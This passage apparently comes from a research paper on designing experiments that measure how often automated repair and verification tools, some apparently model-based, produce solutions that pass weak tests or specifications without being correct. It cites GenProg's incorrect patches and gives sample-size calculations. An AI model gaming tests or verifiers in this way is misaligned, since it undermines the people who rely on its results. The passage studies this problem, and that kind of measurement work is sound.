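Two tools, three doses and two specifications give 12 combinations. The runs with full specifications show how many tasks each tool can solve as intended. A panel should read a sample of the accepted solutions from these runs. Any unintended ones must come from a verifier bug, tampering or a gap in the full specification, because these runs keep the clause that the weaker version removes.

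Varying the specification for each tool matters because its effect can outweigh all others. Qi and colleagues repeated all the GenProg runs that had produced incorrect patches, using corrected scripts and tests that exposed the errors. GenProg found no patches. They suggest that its search space may contain no correct patches for these defects, or its search may be too inefficient to find them. On such tasks, every solution that GenProg finds under weak tests is unintended, whatever the dose.

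To keep harder tasks from distorting the comparison, researchers should give equal weight to each task a tool solves at both doses and report separately the tasks it solves only at the higher dose.

The old tool may no longer be available, especially if it relied on a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn. Researchers can still relabel any saved solutions, but they cannot run the tool with a new budget or specification. To avoid this problem, each new study could include at least one tool from the previous study, preferably one that anyone can download and run.

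### How many solutions are enough?

Suppose the unintended share is p₁ = 5% at one dose and p₂ = 10% at another. For independent solutions, the number needed at each dose is approximately

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two shares, 7.5%. The constants give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The result is about 435 accepted solutions per dose.

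Solutions to the same task are not independent, because a loophole that one attempt finds is often open to the others. If each task contributes m solutions with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten solutions per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so each dose needs about 2,400 accepted solutions from 240 tasks. Drawing more solutions from each task hardly helps, because the experiment would need about 218 tasks even with an unlimited number of solutions from each.

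These figures assume different tasks at each dose. Using the same tasks at each dose cancels some of the variation between tasks. If solutions to the same task at different doses have a correlation of 0.4, the requirement falls from 2,400 to roughly 730 per dose. This reduction applies only to tasks that the tool solves at both doses.

The calculation counts only accepted solutions, so a weak tool that solves one task in five and returns one solution per solved task would need about 2,175 tasks to produce 435 solutions. The frozen sets of 100 *Formal Conjectures* statements are far too small, but the 3,323 Dafny methods with weak specifications that Silva and colleagues identified would be enough.

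Labelling errors increase the required sample size further. If labelling catches half of the unintended solutions and wrongly flags 2% of the intended ones, true shares of 5% and 10% appear as 4.4% and 6.8%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 1,440 independent solutions per dose instead of 435.

Testing whether extra search raises the unintended share more for a new generation of tools is even harder, because it means comparing two increases. Suppose the share rises from 5% to 10% for the old tool and from 5% to 15% for the new one. Detecting the difference between these increases would take about 980 independent accepted solutions for each tool at each level of search, or nearly 4,000 in total.
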